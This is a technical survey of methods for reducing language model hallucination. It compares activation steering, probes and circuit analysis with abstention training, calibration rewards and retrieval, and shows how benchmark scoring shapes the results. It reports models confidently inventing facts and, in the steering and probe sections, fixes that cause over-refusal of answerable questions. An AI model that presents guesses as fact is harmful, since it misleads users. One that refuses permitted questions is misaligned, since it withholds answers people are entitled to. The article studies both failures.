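# Reducing language model hallucination: interpretability-based fixes compared with abstention training, calibration rewards and retrieval

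## What counts as a hallucination and how fixes are scored

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Large language models learn to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and they answer questions the same way, by producing a continuation that their training has made likely. This process doesn't guarantee that the continuation is true. When a model lacks a fact, it can still produce a plausible name, date or court case in the same confident tone as a correct answer.

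Some fixes for hallucination read or alter a language model's activations while it runs. Others train the model to say when it does not know, reward it for confidence that matches its accuracy, or give it documents to answer from. The effect of a fix is usually reported as a drop in a single percentage, the "hallucination rate". That percentage depends heavily on which errors the test provokes and which denominator the testers use, so the definitions need to come before the results.

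### Three failures with one name

The simplest failure is a wrong answer from memory. For example, a model with no documents to consult may give the wrong date when asked when the Recording Industry Association of America certified Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* gold. The correct date is October 23, 2018. This is a sample question from SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*.

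A model can also fail when it has the relevant document. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage stating that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. When a user asks where the games were held according to the passage, the model replies "Paris", which is true but contradicts the passage. In a summary of a contract or a patient's notes, a claim with no basis in the document is a serious error whether or not it is true.

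The remaining type of failure is answering a question that can't be answered. Bang and colleagues asked models about a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, which does not exist, and some models described its collection. Other questions are sensible but leave out necessary information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who knows that the prescription is 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but never mentions the dog's weight. Any specific dose would be a guess, so the right response is to abstain, which includes saying "I don't know", pointing out the missing information or asking for it.

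Researchers do not agree that all of these should be called hallucinations. Bang and colleagues reserve the word for output that conflicts with the model's training data (extrinsic) or with its input (intrinsic), and they call correctness about the world factuality, which they treat separately. On their account, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is out of date, not hallucinating, when it names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. This distinction helps in diagnosing causes but is harder to use for measurement, because outsiders rarely know what a commercial model's training data contained. Bang and colleagues have to assume that it included Wikipedia. Wei and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any false or unsubstantiated output, and most published figures fit this looser sense.

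The choice of which failure to count matters much more than the choice of word, because very different figures could each be reported as a model's hallucination rate. In tests by Bang and colleagues, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave wrong answers to 45% of the short factual questions it attempted and treated invented names as real in 42% of cases, averaged over two sets of names. They also report that the same model had a hallucination rate of 1.5% on a leaderboard for summaries of supplied news articles.

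### Where each kind of fix acts

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or word fragment as a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand of them. Interpretability researchers study what these activations encode, and the fixes based on their work use activations in two main ways.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict some property, such as whether the model's claim is false. The simplest kind multiplies the activations *h* by learned weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and converts the sum into a probability, giving *p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*). A probe becomes a fix only when a developer attaches a rule to it, such as withholding any answer for which *p* exceeds some limit. Steering changes the model's computation directly. The developer picks a direction *v* in the space of activations and adds a multiple of it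 while the model runs, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, in the hope that the later layers will produce more truthful or more cautious text. One of several sources of directions is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active parts at a time, with each part called a feature.

Post-training changes the model itself. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a typical sequence in which a model that can only predict text learns first from example responses, then from human preferences between responses, and more recently from automatic rewards for answers that a program can verify. Abstention training and calibration training both happen at this stage. Refusal-aware fine-tuning, for instance, teaches a model to abstain by pairing questions it cannot answer with an admission of ignorance. Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and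 how often it is right. When a calibrated model gives answers with 75% confidence, three quarters of them are correct.

In retrieval grounding, a search system finds documents relevant to the question and adds their text to the prompt. The model itself is unchanged, and it is meant to answer from those documents.

These categories overlap. For example, a probe's output can serve as a reward in post-training. Bang and colleagues draw a distinction that matters more for scoring, between methods that make a model abstain and methods that give it information. Abstention prevents false statements but adds no knowledge. Retrieval can turn a wrong answer into a right one, but the model may also misreport the retrieved document. Some common measures capture the effects of one kind of method but barely capture those of the other.

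### The AA-Omniscience formulas

*AA-Omniscience*, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tests what models can recall from memory (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The original set has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated pipeline built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. For example, it revised "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The pipeline also tried the questions on models from many laboratories to keep the set hard.

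Models answer without documents or tools. The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, so users who don't include this instruction may well see more guessing. A second model assigns each response one of four grades. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain counts as not attempted.

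Write *c* for the number of correct answers, *p* for partially correct, *i* for incorrect and *a* for abstentions. Then:

Accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

Net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. According to the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a model gains one point for a correct answer, loses one for an incorrect answer and gets zero for abstaining.

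The hallucination rate is calculated only over the questions a model didn't answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer, rather than abstaining or giving a nearly correct one. Because correct answers are left out of the denominator, the rate is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are false. A model that answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and gets the last one wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%. A model that abstains on every question has a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero, which, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested. Of the models tested, the one that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions.

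Researchers use two further measures to avoid rewarding a model simply for abstaining. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers, (*c* + *p* + *i*) divided by the total. Over-refusal is abstention on a question that the model would have answered correctly. Researchers can calculate coverage from the grades, but they must run the same questions with and without the fix to measure over-refusal. The "false refusal rate" of Bang and colleagues avoids the second run by counting every refusal as false, on the assumption that the model should know the answers because the questions come from Wikipedia. This count includes refusals where the model would have answered wrongly, so it generally overstates how often abstaining loses a correct answer.

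Comparing scores from different dates requires care. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the model that grades the answers. In October 2026, it launched the current version of the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 3,000 questions. It had removed the questions that models found too easy and the 600 it had previously published, added new ones and corrected others. Most models score lower on v1.1 as a result, and Artificial Analysis warns against comparing the two versions directly.

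### One thousand questions, four outcomes

To see how the measures behave, suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions and, from memory, answers 500 correctly and 450 incorrectly, and abstains on 50, with no partially correct answers. A developer tries three changes separately on the original model. A probe withholds 250 of the wrong answers and, by mistake, 60 of the correct ones. A coin toss withholds half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones. Retrieval raises the number of correct answers to 700.

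| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Hallucination rate | Wrong among answered | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 500 | 450 | 50 | 95% | 90% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Probe | 440 | 200 | 360 | 64% | 35.7% | 31.3% | 24 |
| Coin toss | 250 | 225 | 525 | 47.5% | 30% | 47.4% | 2.5 |
| Retrieval | 700 | 270 | 30 | 97% | 90% | 27.8% | 43 |

In this example, retrieval cuts wrong answers by 40%, from 450 to 270, but the hallucination rate stays at 90% because abstentions also fall by 40%, from 50 to 30. The rate measures how often the model guesses instead of abstaining when it lacks the answer, and retrieval only reduced how often it lacks the answer.

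The probe, by contrast, cuts the hallucination rate from 90% to 35.7% without adding to the model's knowledge, and the user receives 60 fewer correct answers. These over-refusals make up 12% of the 500 questions that the model had right. This is probably still a good trade, since the probe also removes 250 wrong answers and the net score rises from 5 to 24. The hallucination rate alone could not have established that, because the coin toss achieves a lower rate than the probe while using no information about which answers are false. The coin toss does worse on the other measures: its net score drops to 2.5, and the share of wrong answers among those given stays at 47.4%.

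Bang and colleagues call that last measure, wrong answers divided by attempted answers, the hallucination rate. Of the two real fixes, retrieval has the lower rate on this measure (27.8%, against 31.3% for the probe), but the probe has the lower rate on the AA-Omniscience formula (35.7%, against 90% for retrieval). A reader who compared the probe's rate from one paper with retrieval's rate from another could conclude that either fix is better, even though the underlying answers are the same.

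The net score is harder to game, but it depends on a judgement about how bad a wrong answer is. Wei and colleagues suggested the general form, which subtracts a penalty for each wrong answer, so a model does better to abstain when its confidence is below a certain level. AA-Omniscience sets the penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer, and retrieval then beats the probe by 19 points. If the penalty is nine times the reward, the probe is ahead, with −136 against −173 for retrieval. The two methods score equally when the penalty is about 3.7 times the reward. I would expect the appropriate penalty to be below that level for a trivia app and above it for a pharmacy.

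The same pattern appears in real data. On SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 38.2% of questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the same year, answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly, and abstained on 35%. GPT-4o recalled more, but applying the AA-Omniscience formulas to these figures gives it a hallucination rate of 98% and a net score of about −23, compared with 51% and −7 for Claude.

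### What the other benchmarks test

Short-answer benchmarks such as AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA test recall, and whether a model abstains when recall fails. Each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions must have a single answer that does not change over time. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if a second person independently reached the same answer as its writer, and they estimate that about 3% of the questions are still faulty. Question writers also had to discard any question that four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, all answered correctly. Because this selects for hard questions, a model's error rate on SimpleQA is a poor guide to its error rate in ordinary use.

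SimpleQA grades answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its headline figure is an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. An answer that contradicts the reference is incorrect on SimpleQA even if the model hedges. In contrast, the grading instructions for AA-Omniscience give an example in which the model says it does not know who devised a thought experiment but that it could have been either of two philosophers, and they class this reply as not attempted. A fix that teaches a model to add "I'm not sure" to its guesses could therefore look more effective on one test than on the other.

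Answers of several paragraphs need a different method because each can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. Evaluations with LongFact, a 2024 collection of open-ended prompts, split each answer into individual facts and check each one by web search. Later studies such as *FactAlign* (2024) use the LongFact prompts about objects, which cover 38 topics, add a request for as many details as possible, and report F1@100, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that the search supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target *K* (100 in F1@100), capped at one.

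Whether a fix counts as an improvement can depend on how many supported claims the testers set as the target. Suppose an answer makes 60 claims, of which 48 have support. With a target of 100, its precision is 80%, its recall is 48% and its F1@100 is 60%. A fix then removes the doubtful claims and leaves 36, of which 34 have support. Unsupported claims fall from 12 to 2, but F1@100 drops to 50% because recall falls to 34%. With a target of 32, which Bang and colleagues use in their own long-answer test, both versions reach full recall and the score rises from 89% to 97%.

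Document-grounded benchmarks check a model's output against a supplied text instead of testing what it remembers. Bang and colleagues recommend three. A leaderboard by the firm Vectara scores summaries of news articles, using a model trained to detect inconsistencies with the source. ANAH 2.0 supplies accurate reference documents and reports the share of sentences in the answer that contradict them or lack support in them. FaithEval has about 4,900 problems, whose passages may omit the answer, disagree with one another or contradict common knowledge. In the last case the model has to report what the passage states, so a fix that makes a model more truthful about the world could lower its score. These tests matter most for retrieval, because a system can find the right document and still misreport it.

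Benchmarks of unanswerable questions count abstention as the correct response. AbstentionBench gathers 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions. Kirichenko and colleagues sort them into six groups, including questions with false premises, questions nobody can yet answer, and questions that lack a necessary detail. They made some of the last kind by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary mathematics and science problems. Their main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Because a model that abstains on everything would have perfect recall, the benchmark also includes answerable questions and measures precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. The model that classifies responses as abstentions or answers matched human annotators' labels 88% of the time, so a difference of a few points between two fixes may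 be due entirely to grading error.

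## Steering a model's internal activations

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs, which can change the model's answers without retraining it. The model might give a right answer instead of a wrong one, or it might abstain. Most steering experiments measure some mixture of these two outcomes, so their headline figures need to be broken down by outcome.

### From contrasting questions to a steering vector

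In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, for example, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) looked for a direction that controls abstention in Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model with 36 layers. They began by making 64 pairs of contrasting questions. "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" has an answer the model can know. "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" has the same form but names a book that doesn't exist. They made another 64 pairs for ambiguous questions and 64 for harmful requests.

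They then ran the model on every question and recorded its activations at the last token (a token is a word or word fragment). At each layer they averaged the activations *x*⁺ for questions that call for abstention and the activations *x*⁻ for the others, and subtracted one average from the other:

*r* = mean(*x*⁺) − mean(*x*⁻)

Dividing *r* by its length gives the direction *r̂*. The subtraction cancels what the two sets of questions share, such as being about novels, and leaves their differences, including accidental ones. When Itai and colleagues took the two sets from unrelated datasets instead of using matched pairs, the resulting directions had consistently weaker effects.

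The last step is to add *r̂*, multiplied by a chosen magnitude *m*, to the activations. A positive *m* makes abstention more likely and a negative *m* makes it less likely. No theory predicts which layer to steer or how strongly, so positive and negative values of *m*, ranging in size from 2 to 32, were tested at layer after layer. Steering the early layers often made the text collapse into repetition. The middle layers had the most influence on abstention, and a magnitude of 16 changed the model's behaviour most without ruining much of its output. Random vectors had no such effect, which suggests that the change in abstention depends on the direction and not just on disturbing the activations.

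### Inference-Time Intervention

Three years earlier, *Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI; Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) had used the same idea to make models more truthful. ITI is still a common baseline. It was tested on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions in 38 categories that target common misconceptions. A model that has learned from human writing may repeat a misconception even when its activations encode the correct answer. In LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, Li and colleagues found a 40% gap between how accurately probes could tell true answers from false ones and how accurately the model itself answered. This comparison somewhat favors the probes, because a probe that guesses between true and false is right half the time, while a model writing its own answer has no such guaranteed minimum.

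ITI acts on attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Li and colleagues trained a separate probe on each head, using 5,918 question-and-answer pairs with true or false labels. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%. They picked the *K* heads with the most accurate probes and shifted the output *a* of each one at every step of generation:

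*a*′ = *a* + *ασθ*

Here *θ* is the head's truthful direction, *σ* is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction, and *α* sets the strength of the intervention. They tried setting *θ* to the probe's weights and to the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. They chose *K* and *α* by trial and error. Increasing *α* made the model more truthful but less helpful, so they suggest setting it according to how much the user minds false statements.

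ITI raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Gains were smaller on three benchmarks with other kinds of questions.

Li and colleagues also compared ITI with supervised fine-tuning, in which they trained all of the model's weights to favour TruthfulQA's true answers over its false ones. This training alone changed the model's ordinary behaviour so much that they had to alternate it with training on general web text. They mostly treated prompting and instruction tuning as methods to combine with ITI. They tested few-shot prompting, which puts example questions and answers in the prompt, with and without ITI, and they showed that ITI improved Alpaca, which was already instruction-tuned. ITI's main advantage in this comparison is that it needs only a few hundred labelled examples and no change to the weights. But the baselines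 didn't include refusal-aware fine-tuning or a reward for calibrated confidence, so the comparison can't show whether steering beats training aimed at abstention.

### Choosing when and how to steer

ITI pushes every answer in the same direction and with the same strength, including answers that were already right. Later methods are designed to be more selective. *TruthFlow* (2025) uses a separate correction vector for each question and reports an average gain of 7% in truthfulness on TruthfulQA.

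Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FineSteer*, add a gate that can leave a question alone. They take a set of questions that need correction and find the few dimensions along which these questions' activations vary most. For a new question with activations *h*, the gate computes

*s* = ‖*V*ᵀ(*h* − *μ*)‖² / ‖*h* − *μ*‖²

where *μ* is the average activation of the original questions and *V* holds the chosen dimensions. The score *s* is the share of the new question's distance from the average (squared) that lies within those dimensions. If the score is high, the question resembles the ones that needed correction, and the method steers. It builds the vector by blending several prototypes, each of which represents a typical shift from a bad answer to a good one, and then adds a small learned adjustment.

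Weng and colleagues removed each part of their method in turn on Qwen2.5-7B. The full method raised the truthful share on TruthfulQA from 48.4% to 54.3%, while a single fixed vector raised it to only 50.9%. Without the gate, the truthful share was 54.8%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 97% to 34%. With the gate, accuracy fell only to 95%. Their main tests of side effects used steering meant to block jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into harmful output. Steering for truthfulness might do less damage, but the result is a good reason to test any steered model on unrelated tasks.

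The gate in FineSteer uses only the question. Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, argue that this is too early to tell whether the answer will go wrong. When they applied their probe to TruthfulQA questions without answers, most of its truthfulness estimates fell between 0.3 and 0.5, too close together to guide a decision. Their method checks 24 attention heads after each new token. If the estimated probability of an untrue answer passes a threshold, it deletes the last ten tokens and regenerates them with steering, which is stronger when the probability is higher.

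Backtracking was essential to Cheng and colleagues' method. They tested it on LLaMA2-7B-Chat, multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. The unsteered model scored 66.5% and the full method 80.6%, but the method without backtracking scored only 62.1%. The adaptive steering strength is harder to justify, because removing it raised the score to 82.1%, although it lowered the scores on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions.

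The table puts the truthfulness scores of these methods side by side, as percentages on TruthfulQA.

| Model | Unsteered | ITI | *TruthFlow* | FineSteer | Backtracking | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 32.5 | 65.1 | – | – | – | Li and colleagues |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 66.8 | 94.5 | – | – | 93.9 | Cheng and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 45.5 | 50.4 | 54.8 | 62.4 | – | Weng and colleagues |
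| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 48.4 | 47.9 | 49.9 | 54.3 | – | Weng and colleagues |

The three teams used different models to judge the answers, so only comparisons within a row are reliable. Even so, the effect of ITI ranges from a gain of more than 30 points on Alpaca to a slight loss on Qwen2.5-7B, so a gain on one model is weak evidence that another will improve. The best figures in the last two rows come from the team that designed the winning method.

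Another problem with these scores is that TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so some of the gain may be evasion. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, backtracking raised the truthful share of answers from 66.8% to 93.9%, but the informative share fell from 99.5% to 85.8%. Since 14.2% of answers were uninformative after steering, at least 79.7% must have been both truthful and informative, compared with at most 66.8% before. So at least 13 of the 27 points came from informative answers. For ITI, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 8 of 28 points.

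Such gains are also easier to find on TruthfulQA because the truth about a common misconception is usually well documented, and a model has probably seen it in training. Cheng and colleagues also tested their method on six other multiple-choice tests. Accuracy rose from 60.2% to 93.5% on StoryCloze, where the model picks the sensible ending to a short story, but only from 60.2% to 62.4% on MMLU, which tests knowledge of many academic subjects. This fits the idea that steering brings out abilities a model already has but adds little knowledge.

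### Familiarity features and the "can't answer" circuit

Abstention looks like a more promising target, because models seem to have an internal signal for whether they recognise the subject of a question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this signal in Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if a model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

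They then searched for sparse autoencoder features that separate the two groups. For each feature, they took the share of known entities on which it was active and subtracted the share of unknown entities on which it was active. To find features that generalize across the four entity types, they ranked each feature by its worst score on any type. The top-ranked features were in the middle layers. One is active on "Michael Jordan", and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

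On 100 questions about unknown entities, strengthening the "unknown" feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B raised its refusal rate to almost 100%. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly. For example, it led the model to make up an answer to a question about Wilson Brown, an invented player, that the unsteered model had declined. Ferrando and colleagues also altered the weights so that no part of the model could write to the "unknown" direction, which sharply reduced refusals.

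These interventions were large, with added vectors about twice as long as the activations themselves, and their effects were weaker in the two larger models tested, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They were also indiscriminate, since strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse even a question about a famous basketball player. This may be partly because the feature interferes with recall. Ferrando and colleagues found that it suppresses the attention heads that normally extract facts about an entity.

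Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar arrangement when they traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight production model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude declines unfamiliar questions by default, and "known entity" circuits override that default, sometimes wrongly. This suggests that a hallucination can start when a name is familiar enough to switch off the "can't answer" response but the model lacks the particular fact, so nothing stops it from guessing.

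Fine-tuning seems to teach a model to refuse by using a signal of familiarity that the model already had. Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders from the base version of Gemma 2, which had only learned to predict text, yet the autoencoders' features controlled refusals in the chat version. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism, and they note that Gemma's developers included examples of refusals in fine-tuning to reduce hallucination. Lindsey and colleagues' evidence is less direct because they examined a finished model, in which post-training had already shaped the default. If this account is right, abstention training and steering act on much the same mechanism. Training changes how strong the signal of familiarity must be before the model answers, and steering overrides the signal from outside.

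### Abstaining more, and on the wrong questions

A useful intervention has to increase abstention more on questions that call for it than on questions that don't. Itai and colleagues measured both. Adding their directions at some of the middle layers raised abstention on ambiguous questions and on questions about fictional entities. It could not raise abstention on harmful requests, because the model already refused all of them. But for all three kinds, it also raised abstention on the matched questions that the model should have answered.

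They also found that a direction built from one kind of question changed abstention on the others. The three directions evidently share a component, so steering a model to admit ignorance might also make it refuse ordinary requests more often on safety grounds.

In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) try to limit such over-refusals with a gate. They look for sparse autoencoder features that are active when a model correctly abstains, and for others that are active when it correctly answers. While the model reads the prompt, their method strengthens the first group and suppresses the second, and does so more strongly when the abstention features are already active. In LLaVA-1.6, a model that answers questions about images, this gave a better balance between answering and abstaining than methods that reject low-confidence answers. The gains were clearest when the question did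 not fit the image. With the text model Qwen3.5-2B, the method worked best on mathematics problems and less well on MuSiQue, where answering takes several steps and a supporting document may be missing. The shared component that Itai and colleagues found is apparently not enough to handle every reason for abstaining.

### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* why a model answers an unanswerable question when its activations contain signs that it shouldn't. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, two each from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. The questions came from three benchmarks: KUQ, whose unanswerable questions have no known answer; SQuAD 2.0, where the supplied passage may not contain the answer; and MuSiQue.

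Just before a model writes its first token, it assigns a score *z* to every token in its vocabulary. Nguyen and colleagues listed 17 tokens that tend to open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear". Call this set *A* and the rest of the vocabulary *C*. The commit-abstain margin for an input *x* is

Δ(*x*) = max over *C* of *z*(*x*) − max over *A* of *z*(*x*)

A margin of zero or more means that the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. On average, 27% of the unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more, and Nguyen and colleagues call these false commitments. An answerable question with a negative margin is a false abstention.

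To find which parts of the model control the margin, they attached an adjustable gate to selected attention heads and multilayer perceptrons, the two main components of each layer. Each gate multiplies its component's output by a number between 0 and 1. They first tuned the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Starting from those settings, they repeated the tuning twice, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with added pressure to close every gate. The gates on irrelevant components open or close with the pressure. A component counts as commitment-promoting if its gate stays open under the closing pressure, and as abstention-promoting if its gate stays closed under the opening pressure. Together, these two groups made up between 2.0% and 11.8% of all components, depending on the model, with a median of 5.2%.

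The components that commit a model to answering tend to be in earlier layers, and those that promote abstention in later ones. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the tendency to answer builds up first, and the tendency to abstain comes late and is often too weak to reverse it.

The names of the two groups can be misleading. As Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, the gating method sorts components by whether they raise the margin more on answerable or on unanswerable questions, not by whether they push towards an answer overall. This may help explain why, when they removed the commitment components, 31.7% of test cases flipped from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% flipped the other way, the opposite of what the name suggests.

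Tripling the output of the abstention components lowered the average rate of false commitments from 29.6% to 19.7%. The rate fell in all ten models, but unevenly, from 38.0% to 14.7% in Qwen 4B and only from 43.3% to 40.9% in Gemma 4B. False abstentions rose by nearly as much as false commitments fell, as the table shows.

| Average across ten models | False commitments | False abstentions | Correct decisions |
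|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 29.6% | 32.0% | 69.2% |
| Abstention components × 3 | 19.7% | 41.5% | 69.4% |
| Commitment components × 3 | 41.8% | 21.0% | 68.6% |
| Policy that reads the circuit | 24.5% | 12.7% | 81.4% |

Nguyen and colleagues report the error rates for the first three rows, and the policy's false abstentions and correct decisions. The other figures are calculated from these by assuming that half of the questions are unanswerable, as their results imply. Amplification at this strength made the models more or less likely to answer, but barely changed how often they made the correct decision.

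Amplifying the commitment components a thousandfold almost eliminated false abstentions, with 5.9% remaining in Gemma 12B and no more than 1.9% in any other model. But amplifying the abstention components by the same factor left false commitments within about two points of their original level in eight of the ten models. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the abstention components can't guarantee abstention by themselves.

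This asymmetry is weaker evidence than it seems because the scoring could produce it even if the two groups of components were equally strong. When one component's output becomes a thousand times larger, the model's internal rescaling nearly erases everything else, and the next token may be nonsense. Set *C* contains every token outside the list of 17, so nonsense would count as a commitment. This would make false abstentions easier to eliminate than false commitments. The results at moderate strength better indicate what steering could do in practice.

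Nguyen and colleagues got their best result by reading the circuit without changing it. They trained a small neural network to predict from the contributions of the circuit's components whether a question is answerable, and had the model abstain when the predicted probability was low. This policy made the right decision in 81.4% of cases, 12.2 points more than using the margin alone. A similar network trained on randomly chosen components outside the circuit gave almost no improvement. On two benchmarks not used in training, the policy's average gain was 6.9 points.

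Most of the improvement, however, comes from answering more of the answerable questions. False abstentions fell by about 19 points and false commitments by about 5. A detector called HaMI, which uses a model's full activations instead of the circuit, came within about two points of the policy's average accuracy. The policy is in effect a probe with a well-chosen input. The study covers only the choice between answering and abstaining on questions like these, so it doesn't address wrong answers to questions that have a right answer.

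### Why steering does not supply missing facts

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested whether steering could fix wrong answers of that kind. They gave 500 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA to seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they trained probes to predict whether an answer was wrong. They took the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers at the layer where the probe worked best, and added it at the last token of the prompt. They tried six strengths, from three standard deviations in one direction to three in the other.

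Steering corrected no wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and steering strength. The probes did carry some information about errors, at least in the larger models, so the steering direction was not pure noise. Roy and colleagues suggest that the direction may be a by-product of hallucination rather than a cause, or that the intervention may have been too crude to work.

Their main experiment steered one layer at one position, whereas ITI shifts many attention heads at every token. Steering the final layer also corrected nothing, but they did not test steering at several positions or with sparse autoencoder features. The models are small by current standards, and six of the seven had no post-training.

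A result of exactly zero is a little suspicious. Roy and colleagues report that it held even when the models chose their words with some randomness, which alone would probably correct at least a few wrong answers. It would help to know how often steering changed the answers at all, because an intervention that never took effect would also give zero.

Even taken at face value, the result does not conflict with Ferrando and colleagues' success in steering Gemma 2 towards refusal. Roy and colleagues counted a correction only when the steered answer matched the reference, so a switch from a wrong date to "I don't know" would not have counted. A single steering direction can represent abstention for every question because the desired response is much the same each time, but it cannot hold all the separate facts needed for correct answers, such as the year of a treaty or the author of a novel.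 Steering towards truth in general can help only if the model has already stored the fact but favours a competing answer. This is often the case for the misconceptions in TruthfulQA and probably much less often for obscure trivia.

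## Probes that withhold, correct or reward answers

Roy and colleagues could predict some wrong answers from a model's activations but could not fix them by steering. A probe can still reduce hallucination if the system uses its output to withhold a doubtful answer or have the model reconsider it, or if a developer uses its score as a reward in training.

### Stopping an answer partway

Before the model writes anything, the policy that reads the commit-abstain circuit decides whether to answer. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses probes that score each token as the model writes it, so a system can stop mid-sentence.

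To train these probes, Obeso and colleagues needed long answers with the false parts marked. They collected answers from five open-weight models to questions from LongFact and from LongFact++, their own prompt set, which is ten times larger and includes questions about famous people, court cases and academic citations. Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with web search, then picked out the names, dates, citations and similar entities in each answer and labelled each as supported or not. The labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50. When the researchers planted errors in text based on Wikipedia, Claude found 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

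Their simplest probe is linear and reads a layer near the end of the model. A stronger version adds low-rank adapters (LoRA), small trainable additions to the model's weights that make false entities easier to detect. Unlike a linear probe, the adapters can change what the model writes. Without a penalty on such changes, they cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU from 70.9% to 63.4%. Penalizing departures from the original model's word probabilities brought MMLU accuracy back to 71.2%, and the probe remained almost as accurate.

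Researchers often score a detector by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen false item above a randomly chosen true one. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the LoRA probe had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which samples several continuations and measures how much their meanings differ. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported entities, the probe caught 72% of the false ones.

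Obeso and colleagues then used the LoRA probes to withhold answers on SimpleQA. As soon as any token scored above 0.5, the system stopped the answer and replaced it with an abstention. The table gives their results, and its last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Model | Questions attempted | Correct among attempted | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
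| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.1% → 19.1% | 27.9% → 50.4% | 55% | 83% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 29.5% → 7.6% | 18.6% → 37.6% | 48% | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.8% → 9.2% | 9.1% → 23.2% | 61% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.1% → 2.2% | 19.7% → 48.8% | 46% | 86% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.4% → 11.2% | 5.5% → 11.3% | 71% | 87% |

The probe would reduce Llama-3.3-70B's correct answers from about 212 to 96 per 1,000 questions, and its incorrect answers from about 549 to 95. By the AA-Omniscience formulas, its hallucination rate falls from 70% to 10% and its net score rises from −34 to about zero. At this threshold, a user who minds a wrong answer as much as they value a right one would therefore do about as well with a model that answered nothing. A stricter threshold would probably raise the net score slightly but withhold even more correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider the loss of about half of the correct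 answers too high for practical use.

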